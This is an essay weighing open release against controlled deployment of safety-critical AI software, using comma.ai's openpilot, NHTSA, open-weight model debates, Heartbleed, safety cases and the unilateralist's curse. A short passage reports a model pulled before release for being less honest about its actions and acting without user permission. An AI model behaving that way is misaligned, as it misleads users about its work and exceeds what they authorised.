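# Open release or controlled deployment of safety-critical AI software, and the comparison with Android

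## The driving kit that was given away

Openpilot is a free program that steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. Comma.ai, a start-up in San Francisco, published it in November 2016 for anyone to run, read, change and pass on. Carmakers such as Tesla keep the code for their own systems private and decide which version runs in which car. Both policies have defenders, and the dispute has spread from cars to other software whose mistakes can injure people, including programs that dose insulin.

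### The regulator's letter

Comma.ai first planned to sell its driving kit. Its founder, George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone in 2007 so that it worked with any carrier, presented the Comma One at a technology conference in September 2016. It was priced at $999 plus $24 a month, according to Robohub's *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (2016), and fitted certain Honda and Acura cars. The kit replaced the rear-view mirror, used a camera to monitor the road, and sent commands to the steering, gas pedal and brakes.

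On 27 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to Hotz that it was concerned the kit "would put the safety of your customers and other road users at risk". The agency classed the kit as "replacement motor vehicle equipment", which made comma.ai a manufacturer under federal safety law even though it built no cars.

The letter came with 15 questions, which *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) goes through one by one. NHTSA asked on which roads, at which speeds and in what traffic and weather comma.ai thought a car with the kit could drive safely, and what testing supported this. It also asked what the company had done to keep the kit from interfering with the rest of the car, and what the kit would do in a car that comma.ai did not support. Two questions were about the missing mirror.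 Hotz had until 10 November to reply under oath, with a fine of up to $21,000 for each day he was late.

He cancelled the Comma One the next day, writing on Twitter that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

NHTSA had "strongly encouraged" a delay and asked for information, but it had not banned the kit, as Electrek pointed out at the time. It also warned that it could prohibit the sale if it found the kit defective, according to the Reuters report in Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). Tatarevic thought comma.ai could have answered everything in a day, but VentureBeat reported Hotz as saying that he had ten days to produce a user manual under oath for a product he was not yet selling, and that a mistake in it could have put him in jail. (The deadline was two weeks after the date of the letter, or ten working days.)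 He also had no money for the lawyers he would need, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Why A Hacker Is Giving Away A Special Code That Turns Cars*, a repost of a Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin.

One passage in NHTSA's letter bothered him more than the deadline. The agency thought it highly likely that "some drivers will use your product in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose". A week earlier, comma.ai had told drivers on its blog that they must pay attention and that they kept all their responsibilities when using the kit, but the agency replied that saying so was insufficient. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, observed in Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) that the same objection would apply to Tesla's Autopilot, one of whose users had died in a crash that May. Templeton opposed the letter, which he expected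 to discourage the whole industry, but he conceded that as such a system gets better, drivers rely on it more and look at the road less. Telling them to pay attention does little to prevent this, regardless of who writes the software.

### What comma.ai published, and what it kept

On 30 November Hotz held a press conference in the company's garage and released the technology for free. "We want to be the Android operating system for self-driving cars," he said there, and in an interview with Bloomberg he called Tesla "the iOS of self-driving", Electrek reported. Google publishes the base of its Android phone operating system for any manufacturer to adapt, while Apple's iOS runs only on Apple devices.

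Hotz's comparison with Android was partly about price, since a company with Android's ambitions could hardly charge $999, but it was more about data. In *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016), he said that Google pays for a phone system and gives it away because a free system keeps people on Google's network, and that he wanted drivers on a comma.ai network in the same way. He estimated that if 100 people built the kit at home, comma.ai would have the second-largest such network in the world, after Tesla's. He also claimed that NHTSA had no power over software that nobody sells, which John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog immediately disputed.

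Comma.ai explained in its blog post *The Android of Self Driving Cars* (2016) that the release consisted of openpilot, the driving software, and the plans for NEO, a device to run it. A NEO was an Android phone in a partly 3D-printed body, with a cooling unit and a circuit board that connected it to the car's CAN bus, the network that carries messages between a car's components. The company said that anyone who could use a soldering iron could build one.

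The first version worked on only two cars. According to the project's own description, *openpilot*, it could not engage below 25 mph on the 2016 Acura ILX and stopped steering below 18 mph on the 2016 Honda Civic Touring. After six minutes it told the driver to take the wheel, and it slowed the car if the driver did not.

Comma.ai published openpilot as **source code**, the text of a program as programmers write and read it, so anyone could see how the software controlled the brakes. Within days, Hackaday's *Geohot's Comma.ai Self-Driving Code On GitHub* examined the code and found Python, some C and a set of commands for the CAN bus. Hackaday's writer was surprised by how ordinary it all looked. A programmer could quickly start changing it.

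Even when code is public, copying it requires a **licence**, the terms on which the copyright owner lets others use the work. Comma.ai chose the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive in common use. It allows anyone to run, change, redistribute and sell the software, provided that the original copyright notice and disclaimer of warranty stay attached. The company added a warning in capitals that openpilot was alpha-quality software for research, that it was "NOT A PRODUCT" and that users were responsible for complying with the law.

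A **fork** is a modified version of such software that someone other than the original developer maintains. *A New Chapter*, from the openpilot fork sunnypilot, explains that the fork's developers kept their code closed for a time and later opened it. The MIT licence permits both, so other people can close their versions of an open program. The original developer also cannot withdraw copies that others have made. An early copy of *openpilot*, which lists two supported cars, is still online in another user's account on GitHub, the website where comma.ai published the code.

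To work out from each camera image where the road goes, comma.ai's openpilot used a neural network, a program that learns from examples. In outline, a computer repeatedly runs recorded driving through the network, compares the output with the right answer or with what a human driver did, and adjusts a very large set of numbers to shrink the error. Those numbers are the **weights**, and the network with its final weights is a **trained model**. Openness helps less with a trained model than with code that a programmer wrote. Templeton noted that engineers can inspect every weight and still not understand why the model steers as it does, or know whether a repair for one mistake will hold in other situations.

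Comma.ai did not publish most of its recorded driving data. Hotz told VentureBeat that by September 2016 the company had collected more than 306,000 miles of driving from 738 users of its dashcam app. A finished model can run without the data that trained it, although Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* claimed that the algorithms could not function without this data. The data matters to someone who wants to rebuild the model, retrain it or check what it learned from. Outsiders could therefore run openpilot and alter the code around the model, but comma.ai remained in the best position to improve the model itself. Each copy of openpilot also sent the company its road-facing video, its location and the messages on the car's network, unless the user switched this off. Many AI developers have since made a similar division by releasing **open-weight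 models**, whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data.

The 306,000 miles came from an app that recorded people driving, so they are not a safety record for the kit. The kit itself had covered only about 5,000 miles, a figure Simpson called useless for judging its safety.

### Software that moves a car

Newspapers, and often Hotz himself, called the kit self-driving. Comma.ai's blog was more careful and described lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead. Engineers rate automation on a scale from 0, for none, to 5, for a car that never needs a driver. A system like this is **Level 2 driver assistance**, which means it steers and controls speed but the human must supervise at all times. Openpilot is still a Level 2 system. Comma.ai's current *Safety* page calls the driver's alertness "necessary, but not sufficient"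 for safe use, so openpilot includes driver monitoring, which warns drivers when it detects that they are distracted. In 2016 the kit relied largely on the six-minute limit to keep drivers attentive.

Openpilot is also an example of **safety-critical control software**, software whose commands move a machine or deliver a treatment, so that an error can injure someone. The first difference from a phone app is how fast an error does harm. Comma.ai caps the steering so that openpilot needs at least 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. A Civic is about 1.8 metres wide and an American highway lane about 3.7, so a centred car has a little under a metre on either side. If the software steered as hard as the cap allows in the wrong direction, the wheels would reach the line in roughly 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph would travel 26 metres.

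The cap is meant to give the driver time to react, and Hotz made the same argument for the Comma One. He told Jalopnik, in *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety Of The $999 Self-Driving*, that the kit turned the wheel slowly enough for the driver to correct it in time. That may well be true for a driver who is watching the road with hands near the wheel, but slow steering doesn't help one who is looking at a phone. NHTSA had said in its letter that it expected some drivers to misuse the kit.

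When a phone app fails, it usually freezes or loses some work, the owner restarts it, and the developer releases a fix. Faulty phone software can also do serious damage, mostly to people's money and privacy, but there is often time to notice and respond. Faulty driving software can cause a collision, and a fix released the next day can only help prevent later ones.

The other difference is who bears the risk. A phone owner chooses an app and can delete it. Someone who builds a NEO has also accepted a risk, after reading a warning in capital letters. A cyclist in the next lane has neither accepted the risk nor read the warning, and cannot tell which program is steering the car. Hotz said that the release was for tinkerers, who could already do bad things if they wanted to. His argument addresses malice but not mistakes by well-meaning tinkerers, and NHTSA's letter had already mentioned "other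 road users".

In the autumn of 2016, comma.ai made two plans for much the same technology, and they correspond to the two policies in dispute. The Comma One was to be a **controlled deployment**, in which the maker decides who may run a system and in which version, and can update or withdraw it. Comma.ai had already limited its test programme to people with a supported car, a commute and at least 2,000 points in the company's own scheme. Five weeks after cancelling the Comma One, it turned to **open release**, the publication of software or a trained model so that anyone may run, study, change and share it.

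The release changed who could answer NHTSA's questions. Before it, comma.ai could say which cars the kit supported and what would happen in the others. Korosec reported that half a day after the release, people on internet forums were working out how to adapt the code to older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. They needed nobody's permission, and comma.ai had no way to test what they made. But anyone who doubted the company's word about the brakes could now read the code, which no buyer of a Comma One could have counted on.

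Comma.ai went back to selling hardware, and it recently described *openpilot* as supporting more than 300 cars. The software is still free and under the MIT licence. Hotz made his choice in five weeks, but everyone else who writes AI software that can injure people still has to decide whether to let anyone run and change it or to keep control over who runs it and in which version.

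## The case for open release

Supporters of open release include Hotz, the software engineers who want carmakers to publish their code, and the companies and writers who defended open-weight AI models in 2026. Those who write about AI models mostly have chatbots and coding assistants in mind, but their premises also apply to cars. Supporters make five arguments. Owners should be free to add functions that their car's maker will not sell them. Many contributors improve software faster than one company can. Open release keeps control from gathering in a few firms. A ban gives up definite benefits to avoid speculative harms. The fifth argument is that outsiders can inspect what steers the car. It needs the closest look because it holds for only some parts of a driving system.

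### Owners and contributors

In *Super Hacker George Hotz*, a Reason interview from after the release, the interviewer suggested that Hotz was asking carmakers for forgiveness rather than permission. Hotz replied that he needed neither. "It's your car," he said. His premise is that whoever buys a machine may change it, which matters most when the maker has no interest in selling the change. Electrek reported in 2016 that he was hearing from people who wanted to fit comma.ai's system to Tesla Model S cars that predated Autopilot. In *Self-Driving Cars Should Be Open Source*, a post on Bozho's tech blog, a software engineer points out that farmers already hack their tractors because the manufacturers take too long to fix problems.

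Defenders of open AI models also worry about depending on the company that makes a model. Gladstein's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) describes a dissident planning a protest. Her questions to ChatGPT or Claude would go to a company's servers, where a government can demand them, while questions to a downloaded model would stay on her own laptop. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author calls himself neutral, compares the choice to one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

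The dissident's laptop supports the argument from ownership better than the car does, because faulty steering software can injure people other than the owner. Many places let owners repair their own brakes but still require the brakes to work. Similarly, a right to change a car's software does not include a right to drive the car on public roads regardless of how the software was changed.

Hotz also expected strangers to do much of the work. Each model of car has its own messages for steering, gas and brakes, so someone has to work them out before openpilot can drive it. Comma.ai had 12 people, and Hotz told Reason that getting a carmaker's legal approval would take longer than working out the messages without its help. So he offered $10,000 to anyone who adapted the software to certain new cars. One user had already adapted it to the Chevy Volt, when only 99 people were running openpilot.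 Owners are well placed to do this because they have the car and want the software to work on it.

He also invited competitors to copy the software. "Literally rip us off," he said, adding that comma.ai would use somebody else's localizer, the component that works out where the car is, if it were better. The plan depends on people choosing to share their improvements, because the MIT licence lets them keep their changes private. "It's going to be amazing how fast things move," he told Korosec on the day of the release. Enthusiasm on the first day is weak evidence that openness speeds up development. Adding support for more cars quickly also doesn't necessarily make each one safer.

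### Who controls the software

The main 2026 defence of open release is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft published in July. Its signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Similarly, if a carmaker sends a faulty update to every car it has sold, all of them have the fault by the next morning, and no owner can switch to another supplier's software.

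Lambert and Xu (2026) argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that history supports open release. They say that Linux, a free operating system, broke the hold of Microsoft's Windows, and that Android let many phone makers compete before Apple could control the market. They fear that without open release, Anthropic and OpenAI will divide advanced AI between them. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, calls the danger "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies must rent the tools they use from a handful of companies.

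Publishing software does not guarantee this result, however. If a hundred forks of openpilot all use comma.ai's model, they all share its mistakes, and few of their developers have the driving data to train a replacement. The AI Frontiers essay concedes a similar point about large AI models, which may cost so much that only a few rich firms can build them and decide whether to give them away.

Many of the letter's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the 25 companies that signed at its launch sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to anybody who wants to run a model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell closed models, signed later, but they give up less by supporting other people's freedom to publish than they would by publishing their own best work. When OpenAI released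 an open-weight model in August 2025, it chose one less capable than GPT-5, which it launched two days later and kept closed.

### Release by default

The AI Frontiers essay gives the clearest rule for doubtful cases. Powerful open models should be "permitted by default", and governments should restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. The essay argues that risk depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. An open model's benefits begin on the day of release, so if the predicted catastrophe rests on guesswork, a ban gives up certain benefits to prevent a harm that may never happen. The essay adds that people would not accept limits on groceries, electricity or the web on such evidence.

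This position is more moderate than it may sound. The author grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an equally capable closed one and may be impossible to withdraw, and would accept a duty to have outsiders test frontier models before release and to share the findings. The essay also supports targeted limits on some technologies, such as export controls on weapons control systems. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues more bluntly that the greater risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. US policy moved in this direction on 4 August 2026, when the government applied new testing rules to closed frontier models and exempted open ones, according to Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights").

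But a model that looks safe at release stays public even if its harms later stop being speculative. In August 2025, the AI Frontiers article said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, Astral Codex Ten described AI systems as very good at hacking, maybe superhuman, and reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

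Driving software fits the argument less well. Collisions are a known kind of harm, but it is unknown how many the software adds or prevents. Some of the benefits are also uncertain. A driver on a long commute surely gains some comfort from openpilot, but any claim that it makes the commute safer or more dangerous requires crash data.

### Marginal risk

**Marginal risk** is the additional risk a release creates compared with what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a broad consensus that the openness of AI models should be judged by marginal risk. This risk can be negative, since a release may also reduce a risk.

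Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea into a method for judging the misuse of AI models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. In order, the analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without the release, the defences already in place, the evidence that the release adds risk, the difficulty of defending against that added risk, and what remains uncertain.

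The method also works for accidents. A driver might look at her phone while openpilot steers, fail to notice the car drifting out of its lane, and crash. Taking openpilot away would not turn her into a perfect driver who would have prevented the collision. She would use her car's factory lane keeping and cruise control instead, and probably look at her phone then too. The right comparison is therefore between this driver with openpilot and the same driver with the factory system.

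As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 such drivers each cover 10,000 miles in a year, or 100 million miles in total. They crash twice per million miles when they drive unaided and 2.2 times per million with either system on, because they pay less attention. They also leave openpilot on for longer than the other system.

| System in the car | Miles driven unaided | Miles with the system on | Crashes in a year |
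|---|---|---|---|
| Factory system | 80 million | 20 million | 160 + 44 = 204 |
| Openpilot | 40 million | 60 million | 80 + 132 = 212 |

The marginal risk of openpilot is eight crashes a year, which come from longer use. A comparison with perfect drivers, who never crash, would attribute all 212 crashes to openpilot. Comparing only the crash rates of the two systems would show no difference and miss the eight crashes. If the systems instead made driving safer, at 1.8 crashes per million miles, the same longer use would prevent eight crashes.

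The answer also depends on the car. For the owner of an old Model S without Autopilot, the baseline is unaided driving, which would mean 200 crashes, and openpilot would add 12. Hotz proposed a similar test in the Reason interview, saying that a system is good if people who have it get into half as many accidents as people who don't. But people who install experimental software in their cars may drive differently from everyone else, so it would be fairer to compare the same drivers before and after they install it.

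Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss how risk accumulates, which the OECD's *AI openness* calls the "boiling frog" effect. Each release changes what people can already do, and so raises the baseline for judging the next. If regulators tolerate eight more crashes with each release, five releases add forty crashes, even though no single release looked alarming.

Few studies have measured how much risk open models add beyond that of existing tools. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate this added risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists its size as unclear, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have. When nobody has measured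 the added risk, whether the software is released depends on whether the rules permit release by default or require proof of safety first.

### What inspection can establish

An engineer writing on Bozho's tech blog wants to be able to read the code of any car that drives him. His main example is a Jeep that hackers took over remotely through its entertainment system. Its maker had not published the software, but the hackers worked out how it functioned anyway. They found beginners' mistakes, such as passwords written into the program and a command that anyone could run without identifying themselves. He concludes that secrecy failed to stop the attackers and kept well-meaning programmers from catching the mistakes before the car reached the road.

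For ordinary code, reading can go further than spotting mistakes. It can prove that a program never exceeds a limit. Let L be the hardest that the software may turn the wheel in either direction, and let x be the turn that the driving model requests. Suppose the program sends the steering this command:

max(−L, min(L, x))

A steering limit can be written as max(−L, min(x, L)), where x is the requested steering and L is the limit. The min keeps the command from going above L, and the max keeps it from going below −L. This holds for every x, including requests that no tester thought of. Openpilot has fixed limits on its steering, and anyone can check the lines of code that impose them.

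The proof holds only if every steering command passes through that line and the car runs the code that the reader has read. For the second condition, Bozho's tech blog calls for fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a program file. Changing the file changes its fingerprint, so an owner could compare the fingerprint of the car's software with that of the published version.

But a car can obey its steering limit and still steer into a parked truck. The neural network determines where the car goes, and as Templeton noted, its weights do not explain that decision. They contain no line such as "stop for a red light" that a reader could check.

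Hotz told Reason that programmers once tried to make computers recognise chairs by writing down what a chair is, but a definition such as "a back and four legs" didn't account for bar stools. He thinks nobody can write down what driving is either, which is why openpilot learns it from examples. But a proof needs a written definition to check the program against. Hotz accepted this and said that no one could "constructively prove" what a car running such software does at a stop sign, so he wanted regulators to look at crash statistics.

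Published weights are still useful. Anyone who has them can run the network on recordings of a thousand junctions and count its mistakes, without asking the maker or risking a collision. But this only tests the network on those junctions. Training data may help explain what a model does, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. It might show, for instance, that the training examples included very few cyclists at night. Comma.ai kept most of its driving data private, and the proposal on Bozho's tech blog would let carmakers withhold their datasets and training methods too. It would expose the Jeep's passwords but leave out much of what an inspector would need to judge how the car behaves in traffic.

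### Heartbleed

Even for ordinary code, inspection helps only if somebody does it. Lambert and Xu quote a programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", to which the standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that websites use to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was alive, one computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever lay next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords.

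The flaw in OpenSSL stayed in the published code, where anyone could have read it, for more than two years before it was discovered in April 2014. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (2024) cites researchers' estimates that it affected between 24 and 55% of the most visited websites by then. The project was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), the source code was so hard to understand that it discouraged newcomers, and the project had no guidelines for contributors and a backlog of almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Half the web depended on OpenSSL, but each company that used it could assume that someone else was checking the code.

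Supporters of openness reply that Heartbleed was found and fixed in public. Researchers at Google and at the security firm Codenomicon, none of whom worked for OpenSSL, discovered it independently. The project published a repair on 7 April 2014, within a week of being told, and anyone could check that it worked. Within the month, the Linux Foundation had started a fund for neglected open-source projects, which went on to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers. If OpenSSL had been closed, outsiders could not have read the repair and might never have learned how few people maintained the program. This reply is good, but it covers only what happened after the discovery. Openness had protected nobody from the flaw during the previous two years, and cars with a similar flaw would have been driven throughout that time.

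AI systems have since begun to look for flaws in open code. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve more flaws, and the security company AISLE says that its AI system discovered all of them, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits at least one of the twelve jointly to AISLE's researchers and someone at another company. Some of the flaws dated from 1998, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reported, so they had also survived the extra scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. If AI can review all published code, open projects no longer have to wait for volunteers to find the time. Attackers can use such tools too, so it matters how quickly a fix reaches every copy. In openpilot, a tool like AISLE's could look for a missing check in the code that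 sends commands to the brakes, but if the neural network mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, there is no faulty line of code for the tool to find.

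## The case for controlled deployment

If nobody can tell from openpilot's code whether the car will notice a cyclist, someone has to show it another way. Supporters of controlled deployment want the maker to show it before the software reaches the road, and to keep control of the software afterwards. One supporter in 2016 was John Simpson, who called comma.ai's release "absolutely outrageous" in the article that Consumer Watchdog reposted. He wanted regulators to keep cars with the kit off the highway. Today many supporters are engineers who ask for a **safety case**, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

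### Bystanders

Hotz thought open-source software was "a whole lot more like speech" than like the physical products NHTSA regulates. But in Constellation Research's *Is An Open-Source Self-Driving Car System Really a Good Idea?* (2016), the technology analyst Steve Wilson said that owners should not be free to alter a self-driving car in ways that could endanger other people on the road. He hoped regulators would act before anyone died, and he warned against a software version of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, makes a similar argument for strict regulation in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*.

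But cyclists haven't agreed to ride beside a Tesla on Autopilot or a tired human driver either. Their lack of consent is a reason to give the public a say in what may use the road, though it doesn't by itself justify trusting the manufacturer. Ford had full control over the design of the Pinto, and the car was still unsafe.

California already gave the public such a say in 2016 by requiring a permit for autonomous vehicles. Applicants had to have a $5 million insurance policy and a training programme for drivers. Simpson thought anyone who installed comma.ai's kit could be breaking this law, while Hotz said the kit was driver assistance, like Autopilot, and therefore exempt.

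A permit applicant must also be able to vouch for the software. A carmaker can promise to sell only the version it tested, but the owner of a car that runs a stranger's fork usually can't give a similar assurance. Concern for bystanders therefore supports controlled deployment.

### Taking a release back

In December 2023 Tesla agreed with NHTSA to recall cars with Autopilot because the system did too little to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Shladover thought the remedy, some additional warnings, was too weak. He wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and to drivers who were watching the road. Control over the software let Tesla change all the cars quickly but did not ensure that it made the right change.

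Comma.ai can also publish a fix. If it discovered that openpilot brakes too late for stopped cars, owners who run the official version would get the repair when they updated. Owners who run a fork would have to wait for its developer to add the repair, and if the developer had lost interest, they might never get it or even hear of the fault.

The makers of closed AI models can also cancel a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A developer of open-weight models can cancel a release too, but if the same faults are found a month after publication, they remain in every downloaded copy.

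The inability to recall published software is a stronger argument against publishing an AI model that people can misuse on purpose than against publishing driving software, where the main danger is accidents. Most drivers would probably install an update if they heard that their software had a deadly fault, but someone who downloaded a model to break into computers would keep the version that was best at it.

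### One car, one version

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and makers of cars and medical technology have since adopted it. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Engineers begin it when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

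One hazard in such a case for openpilot might be that the software steers toward the next lane. The engineers would argue that the driver will correct this in time, because the steering limit leaves about 0.9 seconds before the car has moved a metre and driver monitoring keeps the driver's eyes on the road. As evidence, they would test the steering limit on a Honda Civic and measure how quickly attentive drivers react.

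If someone installs the same software in a pickup truck that responds differently to steering commands, the tests on the Civic no longer show how much time the driver has. Someone else might publish a fork that warns distracted drivers later. The steering code is identical and the limit still works, but the safety argument relied on an attentive driver. A fork that only changes the colours on the screen doesn't affect that argument. Somebody who knows the whole argument has to decide which changes do affect it, and a fork's developer gets the code without necessarily getting the test results or the reasons behind the design.

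Hotz preferred to judge driving software by its crash statistics, which would make such an argument unnecessary. The difficulty is that deaths are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Call this rate r, in deaths per mile. If a system is exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is

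(1 − r)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%, so that a system as deadly as human drivers would get that far without a death only one time in twenty. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3.0 / r ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a system is 20% safer than human drivers, which is closer to what its supporters hope for, would take about 11 billion miles.

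Later writers have criticised these calculations. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This affects the figures in the billions, but not the 275 million miles, which come from a formula that does not use the bell curve. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) quotes Phil Koopman, who calls the RAND paper dated and sees several reasons to doubt any conclusion from such a calculation that the cars are acceptably safe. If Koopman is right, 275 million miles without a death would not be enough to show that they are.

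Kalra and Paddock's figures are for fully autonomous cars and all kinds of road. For openpilot, the fair comparison is with people driving similar cars on the same roads. If those roads have half the average death rate, the required distance doubles to 550 million miles.

People have driven 402 million miles with openpilot, Comma.ai says in TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. That total exceeds 275 million miles, but it combines every version of the software and more than 350 car models, an average of roughly 1.1 million miles per model. The miles were also not free of deaths, as NHTSA is investigating five crashes in which three people died. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the agency must first establish which hardware and software each car was running.

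A materially changed fork has to build its safety record again from zero miles. The table is based on each car driving 30 miles a day with the system on, and on all the cars in a row running the same version. The fleet of 30,000 is about the number of vehicles with comma.ai's device, according to TechRadar, and the other two fleets are hypothetical. The last column uses Kalra and Paddock's figure for injuries. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, 3.9 million miles without one is enough.

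| Cars running one version | Miles a day | Time to 275 million miles (deaths) | Time to 3.9 million miles (injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 30 million | 9 days | 3 hours |
| 30,000 | 900,000 | 10 months | 4 days |
| 500 | 15,000 | 50 years | 9 months |

The developer of a fork with 500 users will never be able to show from crash statistics that the software is no deadlier than a human driver. They might be able to show that it injures people no more often, provided that nobody gets hurt for nine months, they hear about every crash, and nobody materially changes the software in the meantime. Waymo, which runs and controls its own fleet of driverless taxis, had data from 7.14 million miles when its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared its injury crashes with those of human drivers.

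### The least cautious developer

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises whenever several people can each take a step that affects everyone. Its example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits soon destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but that made no difference once Austin did.

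In their model, all of these people want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains a random error. Anyone whose estimate is favourable goes ahead. If the step is in fact harmful and each of N people has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a version of some driving software is unsafe and any of ten developers could release it. Each is careful and independently has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. With twenty developers, that chance rises to about 64%. This happens even though no developer is reckless or selfish, because one overly optimistic judgment is enough for a release. If the release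 is irreversible, the others cannot correct the mistake.

The calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same discussions and run many of the same tests. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5% however many developers there were. For forks of openpilot, the chance is probably somewhere between 5% and the calculated figure.

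The effect also depends on how far one release reaches. Suppose a company with 10,000 drivers has a 5% chance of sending them an unsafe version. On average, 500 drivers get unsafe software. If ten fork developers each have 1,000 drivers and the same 5% chance, the average is still 500, but an unsafe release is more likely and each one reaches fewer drivers. The curse is worse when a single release is enough for everybody. A driver who is tired of warnings to watch the road needs to find only one of the ten forks whose developer has removed them. Similarly, if ten companies are able to publish a dangerous AI model, people who want to misuse it need only one of them to do so.

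Bostrom and his co-authors discuss several remedies, including a vote and deference to existing laws and institutions. They consider a case in which two of the three people who can take a step favour it, but nearly all of the millions of others it would affect are against it. They suggest that it may be morally better to count everyone affected. A vote among developers would similarly leave out other road users, who can't vote on every fork, so in practice a regulator would have to decide for them.

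Asking permission has drawbacks too. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether their principle would have made history go better, because much progress came from people who defied the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this admission, but Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

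*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem affects decision-makers less when they know about it, because they can allow for it. In one version of a model by Bostrom and colleagues, someone who decides alone should go ahead if the step looks beneficial at all, but each of four people should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. A fork developer could follow this advice by demanding stronger evidence than seems necessary. But the advice only works if the least cautious developers also follow it, and they worry least about being wrong.

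### Makers also change software, and hide faults

The demand for new evidence after each change also applies to carmakers and AI companies. A carmaker that releases a materially different version every month has to start counting miles again every month. A fleet of a million cars can drive 275 million miles in nine days, but it does so after release, on public roads, around people who have not agreed to the experiment, just as they have not agreed to openpilot. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and they recommend adding simulations, tests of particular situations and pilot studies. A carmaker with a large fleet gets its statistics sooner, but before the first customer drives the car it needs the same kind of evidence from design and testing as any other developer.

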